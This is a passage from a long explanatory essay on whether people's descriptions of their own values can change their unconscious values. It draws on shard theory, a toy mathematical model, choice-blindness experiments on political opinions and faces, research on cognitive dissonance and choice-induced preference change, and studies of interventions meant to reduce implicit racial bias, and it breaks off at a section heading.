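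People may picture themselves in this way thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone a writer admires compliments his essay, he may want to reread it at once. He already knows what it says, so rereading it probably appeals to him because he can imagine her reading each paragraph and liking it. Rival explanations for why people think of themselves in flattering terms include wishful thinking and an evolved instinct for self-deception.

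Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find reading dull, she will tend to see walking as something she truly wants and reading as a bad habit. With bookish friends, she would call reading her real wish and blame the walks on restlessness. This division should also affect which desires she wishes she had and what she uses willpower to do. But she likes both activities whichever friends she has, and even among the walkers she may skip her walk for a book. Other people's approval could thus change which desire she calls her own. For it to change the desire itself, the small reward of picturing her friends' admiration would have to make walking more attractive to her over time, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

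The proposal is speculative in other ways too. Nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons it relies on. It also has trouble explaining why people enforce norms. A woman who hopes that her friends will admire her honesty has a reason to be honest. She has no such reason to punish liars unless she already knows that people who punish liars look honest, and somebody must have punished liars before anyone could learn this. The reply is that anger begins in ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents will buy only one, the sisters may get angry with each other. Onlookers learn that people get angry about what they care about, and can then use anger to show what they care about themselves. If so, approval explains the spread of a shared value better than its origin. That may be enough to explain how describing one's values could change them, since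 people usually take up a new self-description from others who already admire it.

A wish for approval may also change what a person does without changing what she feels. One reader said she was highly sensitive to other people's opinions and had learned to act kindly, but felt little for others and almost no guilt. Her case could have several explanations, including difficulty in noticing her own emotions. But if her account is accurate, approval trained her to act kindly without much changing her feelings.

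People can often avoid disapproval as well. Someone whose friends look down on his hobby may stop mentioning it, decide their opinion is worthless, or find new friends. But the pressure does not always depend on a real audience. A man sitting on a sealed box with a large spider inside can be certain it will not get out and still feel afraid. Similarly, he may feel ashamed of a lie that nobody could discover.

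### Acting the part

A person can start running daily or donating monthly to live up to how they describe themselves, then continue for other reasons. Shard theory, an account of how people acquire values, suggests how this might happen. Its proponents use "value" broadly to mean any influence on a person's decisions that operates in particular circumstances, and they hold that rewards build up these influences.

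Their basic example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. She happens to drink some, the sugar is rewarding, and her brain strengthens the mental steps that led to the drink, such as reaching for the pouch. Later, when she can keep track of things she cannot see, she turns around to get the juice behind her, and the reward strengthens the turning too. At no step did she decide to do whatever produces a reward, so she acquires a tendency to seek juice rather than reward.

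A self-description can start the same process. Suppose a woman decides that she is a swimmer. When the alarm rings she does not want to get up, but she goes to the pool because of how she now thinks of herself, and she enjoys the water. Her enjoyment reinforces the steps that led to it, such as packing her bag and leaving the house. After a few months, she may want to go even on days when she never thinks of herself as a swimmer.

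Acting on a description of one's values can also weaken them. A man who thinks of himself as cultured buys a season ticket to the opera and is bored at every performance. By spring he may dislike opera more than he did before he had seen any. Whether going strengthens or weakens the value depends on how he experiences the performances, which his description of himself doesn't determine.

On this view, self-descriptions influence what people try, and their dispositions determine what they keep doing. Genes account for a good part of the differences between adult personalities. One explanation, which fits this view, is that people experiment with different behavior until well into adulthood and gradually settle into what suits them. Self-descriptions could still make a large difference within the limits set by dispositions, because most people could probably enjoy many more pursuits than they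 have time to try. A woman who would love swimming but never goes will not come to feel drawn to it.

New tendencies also stay tied to the circumstances in which they formed. Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a distant child. Proponents of shard theory explain this by saying that people learned to help children mostly face to face. So a woman who decides that she is generous and volunteers at a local shelter may become warmer toward the people she meets there without giving any more to a famine appeal. Giving to the appeal would also fit her description of herself, but she has only practiced helping people in person.

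A person's self-model may influence her more if acting on it has gone well in the past. If a man's considered plans keep turning out better than he expected, he may begin to feel good about a plan simply because he has thought it through. Someone whose resolutions usually make him miserable may learn to distrust them. The influence of a self-model could therefore differ greatly between people.

Explanations of values by past rewards are hard to test because almost anyone can invent a suitable history afterward. Proponents of shard theory try to show that their theory does rule some claims out. They argue, for example, that a claim that tall sunflowers make people timid must be false, because nothing in people's past would have rewarded timidity near sunflowers. A reader replied that such a history is easy to supply, since sunflowers might remind people of other quiet and pleasant places.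 Someone could just as easily find a forgotten reward behind any self-description that lasted, so a fair test has to specify the reward in advance.

### Noticing and interpreting

What people believe about themselves also affects what they notice. If the teacher comes to suspect that she enjoys influence, she will notice that her mood improves slightly when a colleague asks for her advice, a change she used to attribute to a good night's sleep. Looking for a feeling can even cause it, as when someone becomes anxious by asking herself whether she is anxious.

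Vividly imagining something usually changes a person's reaction to it more than arguing about it does. The woman with the escamoles lost her appetite when she pictured the larvae squirming. Picturing them fried in butter might bring it back, but proof that insects are as clean as shrimp probably wouldn't help much. One suggestion is that the learned feelings that guide choice respond readily to imagined dangers and gains but only weakly to abstract conclusions. A self-description would then work mainly through the scenes it brings to mind. "I am a good father" may not move a man much until it makes him picture his daughter looking for him in the audience.

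A description can affect people even when they know it is false. People hesitate to drink from a cup labeled "poison" even after sticking the label on it themselves. They believe the drink is safe, so their reluctance must come from the word or from what it brings to mind. This supports the first step of the feedback argument, that a description can alter reactions directly and not only by changing what people do. But it also suggests that people need not believe a description for it to affect them. A woman who repeats that she is brave might feel slightly braver while remaining convinced that she is a coward.

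How people interpret an experience affects what they do next. After his first dull evening, the man with the season ticket could conclude that he dislikes opera, that he was tired, or that the production was poor. If he blames the production, he will go again and may learn more about his taste. If he concludes that he dislikes opera, he will stay away. A mistaken self-description can last for years this way, because the person avoids the experiences that would correct it.

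Something similar seems to happen with mood. Millgram and colleagues found in 2015 that depressed people preferred sad music to happy music. In later research, depressed people said they preferred sad music because it relaxed them. Other studies found that happy music improved their mood and sad music made it worse. These studies suggest that people can prolong a state through choices that seem to them to relieve it, though they did not examine how people describe themselves.

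### Being held to it

A person can quietly drop a self-description she has kept private, but once she has announced it, other people may hold her to it. If she says she is a vegetarian and then orders steak, her friends will expect an explanation, though they wouldn't much mind if she said she was hungry and then left her dinner.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that when people attribute beliefs and desires to themselves and one another, they often hold one another to them, which helps to make the attributions true. Tadeusz Zawidzki writes of mindshaping, a wider set of practices that includes imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms. On his view, people understand one another as well as they do largely because these practices have made them more alike and predictable.

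Ian Hacking described a related process involving the categories that experts apply to people. A person who learns that doctors or social scientists have put her in some category may think and act differently as a result, whereas a quark is unaffected by being called a quark. The experts may then find that their description no longer fits and revise it, and people may respond to the revision. Hacking called this a looping effect. For example, a boy who hears that he is an introvert may turn down invitations he would have half enjoyed, until his friends stop inviting him, which gives him more evidence that he is an introvert.

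Someone who describes herself in public can therefore change her surroundings. If the teacher tells her colleagues that status does not interest her, they may stop asking her to join committees, or tease her when she tries to get a seat on one. Either way, she will have fewer chances to enjoy influence. She might then come to want it less, or she might miss the committees badly.

Friends, relatives and employers also remember how a person used to be and keep treating her accordingly. Her job and relationships tend to draw her back to her usual ways after a holiday or an illness. A new self-description may therefore take hold more easily in a town where nobody knows her.

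The effect also depends on who applies the description. Thirteen-year-olds tend to admire and copy seventeen-year-olds, and to ignore or defy forty-year-olds. A father who calls his son studious may make studying less attractive to the boy, while the same remark from an older cousin might make him proud of it.

### Does reflection only summarize?

Shard theory also suggests a rival view, that people's tendencies mostly shape their descriptions of their values. On this view, people acquire many separate tendencies from experience and only later put them into words. Someone who lists her values in a quiet study will produce a list that fits the tendencies active there. This could be why moral theories so often run into counterexamples. A philosopher may feel sure that only joy matters until an example about grief or honor brings out tendencies that were inactive when he formed the theory.

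The online essay *Value Formation* models a version of this picture using a learning agent. The agent begins with many narrow habits, each responding to some part of its surroundings. It also has a general ability to solve problems, but it cannot see directly why its habits work. Instead, it notes which habits occur together, imagines situations to see how it would react, and infers what each habit tends to bring about. Then it looks for a more general aim that would account for several habits.

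In one of the essay's examples, a boy from a wealthy family grows up with a taste for expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that he really values the high status they signify. He would then gladly trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, although the trade would have made no sense to him as a child. In another example, a woman who has always recoiled from murder decides that she does so because she dislikes people dying. She might then be willing to kill a murderer to save his future victims, which her original aversion would have prevented.

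When two tendencies conflict, the stronger usually wins, but reflecting on them can sometimes reveal a way around the conflict. A smoker who cares about his health may work out that he smokes partly to relax and partly to look cool. He can then look for something harmless that does both. The essay's example is a stylish fidget toy.

The order of a person's experiences can affect their conscious values as much as the content does. Suppose a man likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them, and wants to flee when one is nearby, all with equal strength. He lives where spiders are rare, so he mostly encounters them in pictures and articles, and he concludes that he likes spiders. If he then moves to a country full of them, he may decide that he likes them only from a distance, or he may treat his fear as an obstacle to overcome. Had he lived among spiders from the start, he might have concluded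 that they are fairly interesting but frightening. Two people with identical tendencies can therefore form different conscious values, even if describing those tendencies doesn't change them.

Some tendencies also interfere with reflection. A man who refuses to consider any argument that he should hate his friends will keep his loyalty whatever else he concludes. Other people skip reflection by adopting the ready-made answer of an ideology or religion, and the values they then state may have little to do with the tendencies they began with.

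A person's tendencies come first and the description organizes them, but *Value Formation* allows that the description can then change the tendencies. When someone holds a general value for a while, acting on it brings rewards, and a new tendency forms around it. The older tendencies may fade because the general value now gets the reinforcement that used to maintain them. The man who loved silk pillows may end up strongly drawn to status, with no special fondness for silk. The essay contrasts people with an AI system whose learned habits no longer change. If such a system summarized its habits badly, it could go back to them and start again, whereas a person's old habits might be gone.

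The two pictures differ on where new values can come from. If reflection only summarizes a person's tendencies, a description that matches none of them should have no influence on her, and she should soon abandon it. According to the feedback argument, she could come to hold the values it describes if acting on them brought her some reward. Neither shard theory nor *Value Formation* settles this, since both rest largely on everyday examples.

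### A toy model

A toy model, with invented numbers, can show how the outcome depends on the strength of each influence. Let *v* be the strength of a man's unconscious value on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* the strength he believes it has. The value might be generosity, with *v* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.8, so that he thinks of himself as a generous man but feels little pull to give. Each month,

*v* gains *a*(*s* − *v*), and *s* gains *b*(*v* − *s*).

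Here *a* is the influence of his self-model on his value, and *b* is how readily he corrects his self-model. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, *v* rises to 0.26 in the first month and *s* falls to 0.62. After five months they are at about 0.34 and 0.38. The sum *bv* + *as* never changes, because each month adds *ab*(*s* − *v*) to one of its terms and takes the same amount from the other. Using the starting values, *v* and *s* must therefore meet at

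(*bv* + *as*)/(*a* + *b*) = (0.06 + 0.08)/0.4 = 0.35.

He has become somewhat more generous and much more realistic about himself. If *a* = 0, his self-model describes his generosity without changing it, and the two meet at 0.2. If *b* = 0, he never corrects his opinion of himself, and his generosity eventually rises to match it at 0.8.

His self-model ends up accurate in all of these cases. Someone who met him only at the end could not tell whether he had learned what he was already like or had changed to match his self-model.

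The model also gives some reason to doubt that *a* is large, at least for broad motives. The gap between *v* and *s* shrinks by the fraction *a* + *b* each month, or 40% in the example. If either influence were that strong in real life, most adults' descriptions of themselves would match their motives closely. But questionnaires and picture stories correlate only weakly, and poor measurement only partly explains this. The weak correlation suggests that, for motives such as achievement and power, both influences are weak or something else keeps driving self-descriptions and motives apart.

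In this simple version, *v* and *s* can come to rest wherever they are equal, so a small push to either has only a small effect. Things are different if a person's tendencies respond sharply to her self-model around the middle of the scale and hardly at all near the ends. A woman who half thinks of herself as a runner may go out only in fine weather. If she were slightly more convinced, she might join a club, and then the other members would get her out in the rain. To represent this, let *s* keep up with *v*, while *v* settles at

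1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*s* − 0.5))),

where *k* measures how sharply her tendencies respond. If *k* = 2, there is only one resting point, at 0.5. Starting from 0.4, she moves to 0.45, then 0.475, and so on toward the middle, and she would reach the same place from 0.6.

If *k* = 10, there are two stable resting points, near 0.007 and 0.993. If she starts at 0.4, she falls to 0.27, 0.09 and 0.02 and ends up hardly running at all, but if she starts at 0.6, she climbs to 0.73, 0.91 and 0.98. She could in principle stay at exactly 0.5, but the slightest push would carry her away from it. The single stable point gives way to two as *k* passes 4, where the slope of the curve at its midpoint, *k*/4, reaches 1.

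Two women who started out almost alike could therefore become a devoted runner and someone who never runs, and each would describe herself correctly. Accuracy alone would give neither a reason to prefer her own outcome to the other's. The woman who never runs also couldn't become a runner through a small effort of imagination. If she reached only 0.3, she would slide back. She would have to get past 0.5, and her behavior would have to follow.

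The model shows only what could happen. Nobody has measured *k*, the S-shaped curve is an assumption, and real people have many values that compete for the same time. The size of *a* also has to be estimated from data, which is hard to do by observing people whose self-models are already accurate. A more direct method is to give people a false description of themselves and see whether anything besides their self-description changes.

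## What happens when people are misled about their own attitudes?

Suppose a woman marks on a questionnaire that she strongly favors free homework help for all schoolchildren. A researcher secretly moves her mark to the opposite side of the scale and shows it to her, and she takes it for her own answer. She has received no new arguments or information about homework help, so only her belief about her own opinion has changed. If her opinion then moves toward the false answer, that belief is the most likely cause. In the toy model, the researcher has changed *s* but not *v*, so any later change in *v* has to come from *a*, the influence of the self-model.

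The method works because people often fail to notice such changes. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden call this choice blindness. In their first experiment, in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

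### Altered answers to a political survey

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), tested whether the effects of such a mistake last. They studied 140 people recruited on the Lund campus, then repeated the experiment with 232 more. On a tablet, participants read twelve statements about Swedish health care, education and the environment, such as "the state should take back control of schools from local councils". They marked how much they agreed with each on a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree" and rated how certain they were.

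The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of the four across the midpoint, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to disagree. Anyone who objected could press a button and mark the line again. Participants in the acknowledge group read each statement aloud and said where their mark was and what it meant. Those in the explain group also gave their reasons. A few minutes later everyone filled in a paper questionnaire that repeated the four statements among others, and about a week later they filled in another. The researchers told them about the altered answers only after this second questionnaire.

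Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50.4% in the second. They were more likely to correct answers they had given with confidence. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers also corrected more, but people more involved in politics did not.

The explanations for altered answers could be quite fluent. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) gives an example from a later study, in which a woman had marked 93% agreement with bringing back a tax on the rich. When she saw a mark at 15% instead, she explained that people who earn more have often studied hard to get there and shouldn't be punished for it.

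When participants accepted an altered answer, their later ratings moved toward it. Across the two experiments combined, ratings in the acknowledge group shifted by an estimated 20 millimeters or so on a 100-millimeter line on the same day, and by about 10 millimeters a week later. The corresponding shifts in the explain group were about 30 and 20 millimeters. When participants had corrected the alteration, their ratings moved by no more than about 4 millimeters. In the second experiment, 47% of ratings for accepted alterations were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer after a week, compared with 17% for answers the software had not altered.

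These figures may be skewed because participants chose which alterations to accept. They mostly accepted those that reversed an opinion they were unsure of, and such opinions might have drifted anyway. But the software chose at random which answers to alter, so a fairer test compares all the altered answers, corrected or not, with all the unaltered ones. By this measure, the altered answers had shifted about 5 millimeters further after a week in the first experiment, and about 7 in the second. If the whole difference came from the half that people accepted, those answers moved by about 9 and 15 millimeters, not far from the original estimates.

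The effect of explaining is less certain. The explain group corrected about 55% of the alterations and the acknowledge group about 45%, so the two groups may have accepted somewhat different kinds of answers. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 millimeters to the same-day shift, an increase not distinguishable from zero in either experiment. People who talked longer about an accepted answer did not shift further.

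It is also unclear what a new rating measures, because it is another self-description, given just after the researchers altered the participant's earlier one. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people may remember both their original answer and the false one and settle somewhere between them. For example, someone who marked 80 and then saw a mark at 25 might put her next one near 52. She would then be estimating her opinion from two records, one of them false, and the opinion itself might not have changed.

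The toy model shows why a week is too short to settle this. Suppose the woman's support for homework help is really *v* = 0.8 and the researcher has convinced her that it is *s* = 0.2. If her self-model has no influence (*a* = 0) and *b* = 0.3, *s* climbs to 0.38, 0.51 and 0.59, and eventually returns to 0.8. If *a* = 0.1, *s* climbs similarly at first, but *v* falls to meet it at 0.65. Her ratings begin to recover in both cases, and only the level where they stop shows whether her opinion changed. Both groups in the experiment recovered about 10 millimeters within the week, but with only two later ratings, we can't tell whether they would have recovered the rest.

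### Faces

If people are consulting a record of their opinions, they should rely on it less when they can look again. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had forty people choose a face from each of fifteen pairs, and in three pairs switched the chosen face with the rejected one. Participants later chose again from all the pairs. They picked their original choice in 93.3% of comparable unswitched pairs, but in only 56.6% of the switched ones. When they hadn't noticed the switch, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

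At the end, participants rated each face on its own from 1 to 10. In the unswitched pairs, the face they had first chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the one they had rejected, compared with only 0.2 points higher in the switched pairs.

Participants had also spent longer looking at the face they received, and people often come to like what they have seen more of. To check this, the researchers gave another group the rejected face to look at for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These people later repeated their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they preferred. In a matching group that experienced secret switches, people repeated their first choice 61.6% of the time after a switch and 83.3% when there was no switch. The drop from exposure was almost half as large as the drop from switching, so exposure may explain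 some of the effect but seems too weak to explain all of it, though each group had only twenty people.

The change in taste may be brief. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computerized version in Singapore. Shortly after the choices, participants rated the face they had chosen 0.91 standard deviations higher than the alternative if they had explained their real choice, but only 0.38 higher if they had explained a switched one. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online, on average sixteen days later. By then the gaps were 0.58 for real choices and 0.55 for switched ones, close to the 0.54 for pairs they had never explained, so the false feedback no longer had a visible effect.

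False feedback affected political opinions for a week, but its effect on preferences among strangers' faces had gone by the second test. That test came after a delay nine days longer, which could account for the difference. People can also put a political position into words and remember it ("I was against that one"), whereas few could do the same for one of forty unfamiliar faces. If memory for such statements explains why the political shift lasted, the lasting change was mainly in what people believed about themselves.

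### Noticing and keeping quiet

All of these experiments assume that people who accept a false answer believe it is theirs. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many of them know it isn't. They had 64 people choose between pairs of pictures, and switched eight of the choices. Before explaining a choice, participants looked at the picture for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more after switches, whether or not they mentioned the switch. Afterward, participants often indicated that they had noticed switches they hadn't mentioned. A person might keep quiet because she thinks she pressed the wrong key, or because contradicting an experimenter feels rude.

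If the participants in the political survey had done the same, many of them would never have held a false belief about themselves, and their later answers might only show a wish to look consistent. But a wide pupil doesn't prove that someone knew what had happened, and the first of the two pupil experiments had data on unreported switches from only eleven people. Strandberg also found that survey participants who corrected an altered answer almost never suspected a trick, and generally thought they had made a mistake or changed their minds. Participants who had noticed a trick would also be unlikely to keep up the pretense on paper a week later just to be polite.

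People may also sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) gave people in Argentina false feedback about their political views. Participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not notice the alteration. Some trace of the original opinion may therefore remain while a person argues against it.

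### Self-perception and dissonance

Two older theories explain how a false belief about an attitude could change it. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people learn their own attitudes partly the way they learn other people's, by watching behavior. When a person's inner evidence is weak, she infers her attitude from what she has done, as an outside observer would. On this account, the woman who sees her mark on the wrong side of the line concludes that she must oppose homework help.

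Leon Festinger instead proposed, in his theory of cognitive dissonance, that people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions conflict, and change one of them to relieve it. On this account, she would come to oppose homework help because she is uncomfortable favoring it while looking at evidence that she doesn't.

Strandberg prefers self-perception because participants in hundreds of interviews showed no sign of this discomfort. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), people with a strong preference for consistency were no more likely than others to correct altered answers, which also counts somewhat against dissonance. Johansson and colleagues also argued against it from an eye-tracking study in which pupils widened only when participants noticed a switch. That argument is now much weaker because Grassi and colleagues found the opposite.

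Much of the traditional evidence for dissonance comes from choices between similar things. In 1956, Jack Brehm found that after people chose between two items they liked about equally, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation, according to *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes* (2023), is that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, so people play down what they gave up or play up what they chose.

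### Apparent change without real change

In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that ratings would spread apart in this way even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man rates two paintings 5 out of 10. He really likes one at 6 and the other at 4, but his first ratings were imprecise. His second ratings are accurate on average, and he chooses the painting he really prefers 80% of the time. The average second rating of the painting he chooses is then

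(0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 4) = 5.6,

and that of the painting he rejects is 4.4. The ratings have moved 1.2 points apart although his taste is the same as before. His choice has only told the researcher which painting he liked better all along.

Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate paintings twice before choosing between them. Although the choice came too late to affect either rating, people tended to rate the paintings they later chose higher the second time and the ones they later rejected lower.

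This doesn't prove that choosing has no effect. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (2012) reports Sagarin and Skowronski's reply that the problem shrinks as choices become more random. If the man picked the painting he preferred only half the time, both averages in the example would be 5. But choices in ordinary experiments are not that random, so decades of results became hard to interpret.

Researchers can avoid the problem by secretly switching the options, which lets them control which one participants believe they chose. Johansson and colleagues sorted their trials by whether the participant had received the left or the right face, regardless of which one she had wanted. In both sets of trials, people later tended to prefer the face they had received.

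Tali Sharot and her colleagues told people that the names of holiday destinations would flash by too quickly to see, and asked them to choose between them. The screen actually showed only nonsense symbols, so the choices could not reveal what anyone liked. People still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, they did not do so when they thought a computer had made the choice. A follow-up by Sharot's team, *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), found that preferences were still changed 2.5 to 3 years after people had chosen between destinations.

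That is far longer than the change in taste for faces seems to have lasted in Singapore. One possible reason is that holiday destinations keep coming up in conversation and advertisements, so a person who believes she would like Greece has many occasions to picture herself there, but she may never have reason to think about a stranger's photograph again. If so, the false belief lasted because she kept acting on it, or at least thinking about it, as we would expect from the feedback argument. The researchers did not test this explanation.

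Choosing probably has a real but modest effect on preferences. Johansson and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Izuma and Murayama, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, which reported an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations across four studies that avoided the artifact. Enisman and colleagues pooled a larger set of such studies in 2021 and also concluded that choices change preferences. Most of these experiments use options that people like about equally, so they are a poor guide to whether someone could talk herself out of a strongly held value.

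In another classic method, called induced compliance, researchers ask people to argue against their own view. According to dissonance theory, those who felt free to refuse should change their attitudes more, because they have no excuse for what they wrote. In 2024, Vaidis and colleagues tested this in many laboratories at once. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that they were free to refuse made no detectable difference. This is also a problem for self-perception theory, since people can infer little about their own attitudes from an essay they had to write. A simpler explanation is that people found some of their own arguments convincing.

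The same explanation may apply to the survey participants who had to give reasons for an altered answer. They had to defend a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier, and some of their own reasons may have persuaded them. The explanation applies less well to the acknowledge group, who gave no reasons aloud but whose accepted answers were still about 10 millimeters from the originals a week later.

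### Misdescribing an old choice or making a new one

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, distinguish two accounts of a person who defends an answer she never gave. On the choice error account, the woman still favors homework help and is wrong about her own opinion. On the choice change account, she now opposes it and is right about that opinion, but doesn't realize that she thought otherwise ten minutes ago. They doubt that either account fits every experiment, but think choice change better explains at least some, particularly those about moral and political opinions.

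Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett give two main reasons for taking the new answer seriously. First, when someone sincerely says what she prefers and can defend it, others should believe her unless they have good grounds for doubt. A different answer earlier in the day isn't enough, because people change their minds, often without knowing why. Second, they think the new attitude is more than a momentary slip because it predicts what people do later. People choose the face they were wrongly told they had chosen, and they repeat the altered political opinion a week afterward.

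The second reason is weaker than it looks, because someone who was simply mistaken would often behave the same way. A diner who wrongly believes that he enjoyed the lamb last time may order it again. His order shows that the belief guides his choice, but not that he likes lamb. Eating it will make that clearer. The survey participants who repeated an altered answer had no similar test, because nothing they experienced during the week was likely to depend on who runs Swedish schools.

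Transparency helps explain a real change of mind. If the experimenter asks the woman why she opposes free homework help, she will think about homework help rather than about herself. She may notice that the money could go to pupils who are struggling, and find that this matters to her. Her new opinion then rests on a reason she accepts, like many of her other opinions, although she would not have looked for that reason without the trick. In this case the false self-description changed her mind indirectly, by leading her to look for arguments on one side.

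A third possibility is that she had no settled opinion before she was asked. Johansson and colleagues reply that when the faces were not switched, participants chose the same face again 93.3% of the time, which suggests a stable preference. But if people like a face more because they believe they chose it, their first choice would have made them more likely to choose that face again, even without a switch. The 93.3% may partly reflect this effect.

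### Did anything besides the self-description change?

The feedback argument concludes that a self-model can change unconscious values. The political experiment recorded only what people said they thought, and what people say about even their deepest concerns can depend on how they are asked. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) cites a study in which participants chose the most important thing to them from a list, and 61.5% picked preparing their children for life. When others answered the same question in their own words, only 4.6% said anything similar. This difference in answers is not evidence that the list changed what people valued.

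A view on who should run Swedish schools is also much narrower than a value. A woman could change her mind about it and still care just as much about equality, if she decided that local councils served poor pupils better. Her deeper concerns might even have made the new position easy to accept, since most policies can be defended from more than one side.

People can accept a false description of their attitudes without changing even closely related opinions. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Strandberg and his colleagues asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve leadership qualities, then secretly moved many of the one-sided ratings toward the middle. Most participants accepted the altered ratings and explained why they were open-minded, some by citing how their parents had raised them. But the overall ratings they then gave each candidate did not differ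 from those of people who had received no false feedback. The Argentine participants' voting intentions didn't change either, although an earlier Swedish experiment had found that false feedback could change how people intended to vote.

The experiments on faces come closer to measuring an unconscious value, because finding a face attractive is a reaction as well as an opinion. The false belief changed which faces people picked and how they rated each face on its own, at least for an hour or so. But if the result in Singapore is typical, the new reaction did not become a stable tendency.

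This is not very surprising, because the feedback argument relies mostly on what people do and enjoy over months. People in these experiments received only one false report, so the results show whether a belief about oneself can change one's answers and immediate reactions, but barely test the slower process. The lack of a lasting change in taste is therefore only weak evidence against the argument. Nobody checked whether anything besides people's answers changed in the week-long political shift, so that result is weak evidence for it.

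Strandberg and colleagues note that nobody knows whether people would become more altruistic, fair or patriotic after accepting and defending false feedback about their values. An experimenter could let people believe they had rated generosity as more important than they had. Months later, someone with no visible connection to the study could ask them for a donation. If they gave more than a comparison group, they might still only be living up to what they believed about themselves. The experimenter would also need to know whether they enjoyed giving more, or had begun to notice other people's needs unprompted. Research on deliberate attempts to change automatic reactions has at least measured those reactions separately from self-reports.

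## Can people change their unconscious values on purpose?

A man who believes in racial equality notices that he feels more at ease with white strangers than with Black ones, and he wants to change. He could watch himself and act more fairly, and even come to say that equality matters more to him, without feeling any different when a Black stranger sits down beside him. His conscious value will have changed an unconscious one only if the unease fades even when he isn't guarding against it.

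Researchers have studied all of these outcomes, but seldom in the same people. Some measure automatic reactions, others ask people about their values or personalities, and a few record what people do. In most of the experiments, the researchers also choose what to try to change, and the participants may never have asked for it.

### Automatic reactions to race

The usual measure of automatic reactions is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. A participant sorts faces and words as fast as she can using two keys. In one part, white faces share a key with good words and Black faces share the other with bad words. In another part, the pairings are reversed. If she is faster when white faces are paired with good words, her score indicates an automatic preference for white people.

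Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing implicit racial preferences*, compared seventeen ways of reducing these preferences. Eight of them reduced the preferences on a test taken immediately afterward, but only one of those eight was among the five interventions that appealed to people's egalitarian values. Participants in that one read and summarized an argument for multiculturalism, but the researchers also told them to think "Black = Good" during the test, which may explain much of the effect.

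Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, then tested whether the effects of the successful interventions lasted. About 6,300 non-Black students took the IAT right after an intervention and again online, on average two or three days later. In the most effective intervention, students read a story in which a white man attacks them and a young Black man rescues them. In another, they committed to an if-then plan to think "good" when they saw a Black face. A sham intervention only taught people how to fake the test. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the preference, in standard deviations, compared with a group that had no intervention.

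| Intervention | Right after | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to fake the test (sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Story with a white attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| If-then plan to think "good" | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practice test with admired Black and notorious white people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Dodgeball game with Black teammates and unfair white opponents | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Imagined nuclear war with Black friends and white enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 |
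| Reading in favor of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Responding only to Black faces paired with good words | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Seeing Black faces with positive words and white faces with negative ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The average effect of the eight real interventions was 0.35 right after the session and about 0.06 a few days later. The if-then plan came closest to a lasting effect, but Lai and colleagues thought this was probably due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Students who returned sooner showed no more change than those who returned later, so the effects had probably disappeared within a day or so.

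It is also doubtful that the immediate changes in scores reflected much change in attitudes. The sham had by far the largest effect, although nobody thinks it made participants warmer toward Black people. Several of the real interventions told participants to keep the story or their imagined friends in mind during the test, and their scores may have changed because they followed this instruction.

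The students also rated how important it was to them personally to respond without prejudice. They averaged 5.65 out of 7, so most already held the conscious value. But before the interventions, this rating correlated only −.09 with their automatic preference, and the interventions worked no better for those who cared more. The students' first and last IAT scores correlated only .25. If we take that as the test's reliability and correct for it, as with the picture stories, the −.09 becomes −.09/√.25, or −.18. Even then, the conscious value and the automatic preference would share only about three percent of their variation.

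Longer training has not clearly done better. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* describes a trial in which 91 students either received training in breaking the "habit" of prejudice or served as controls. The trained students' IAT scores fell and were still lower eight weeks later. They also became more concerned about racial bias. Two larger trials also found this increase in concern, but according to Lai and colleagues, larger replications did not reproduce the lasting change in automatic preference. Training therefore seems to strengthen people's conscious opposition to prejudice more reliably than it changes their automatic reactions. Similarly, in a pilot program for 36 people who treat children with sickle cell disease, reported in *Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias*, 29 showed a preference for white adult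 faces beforehand and 28 did three months afterward.

### What the test measures

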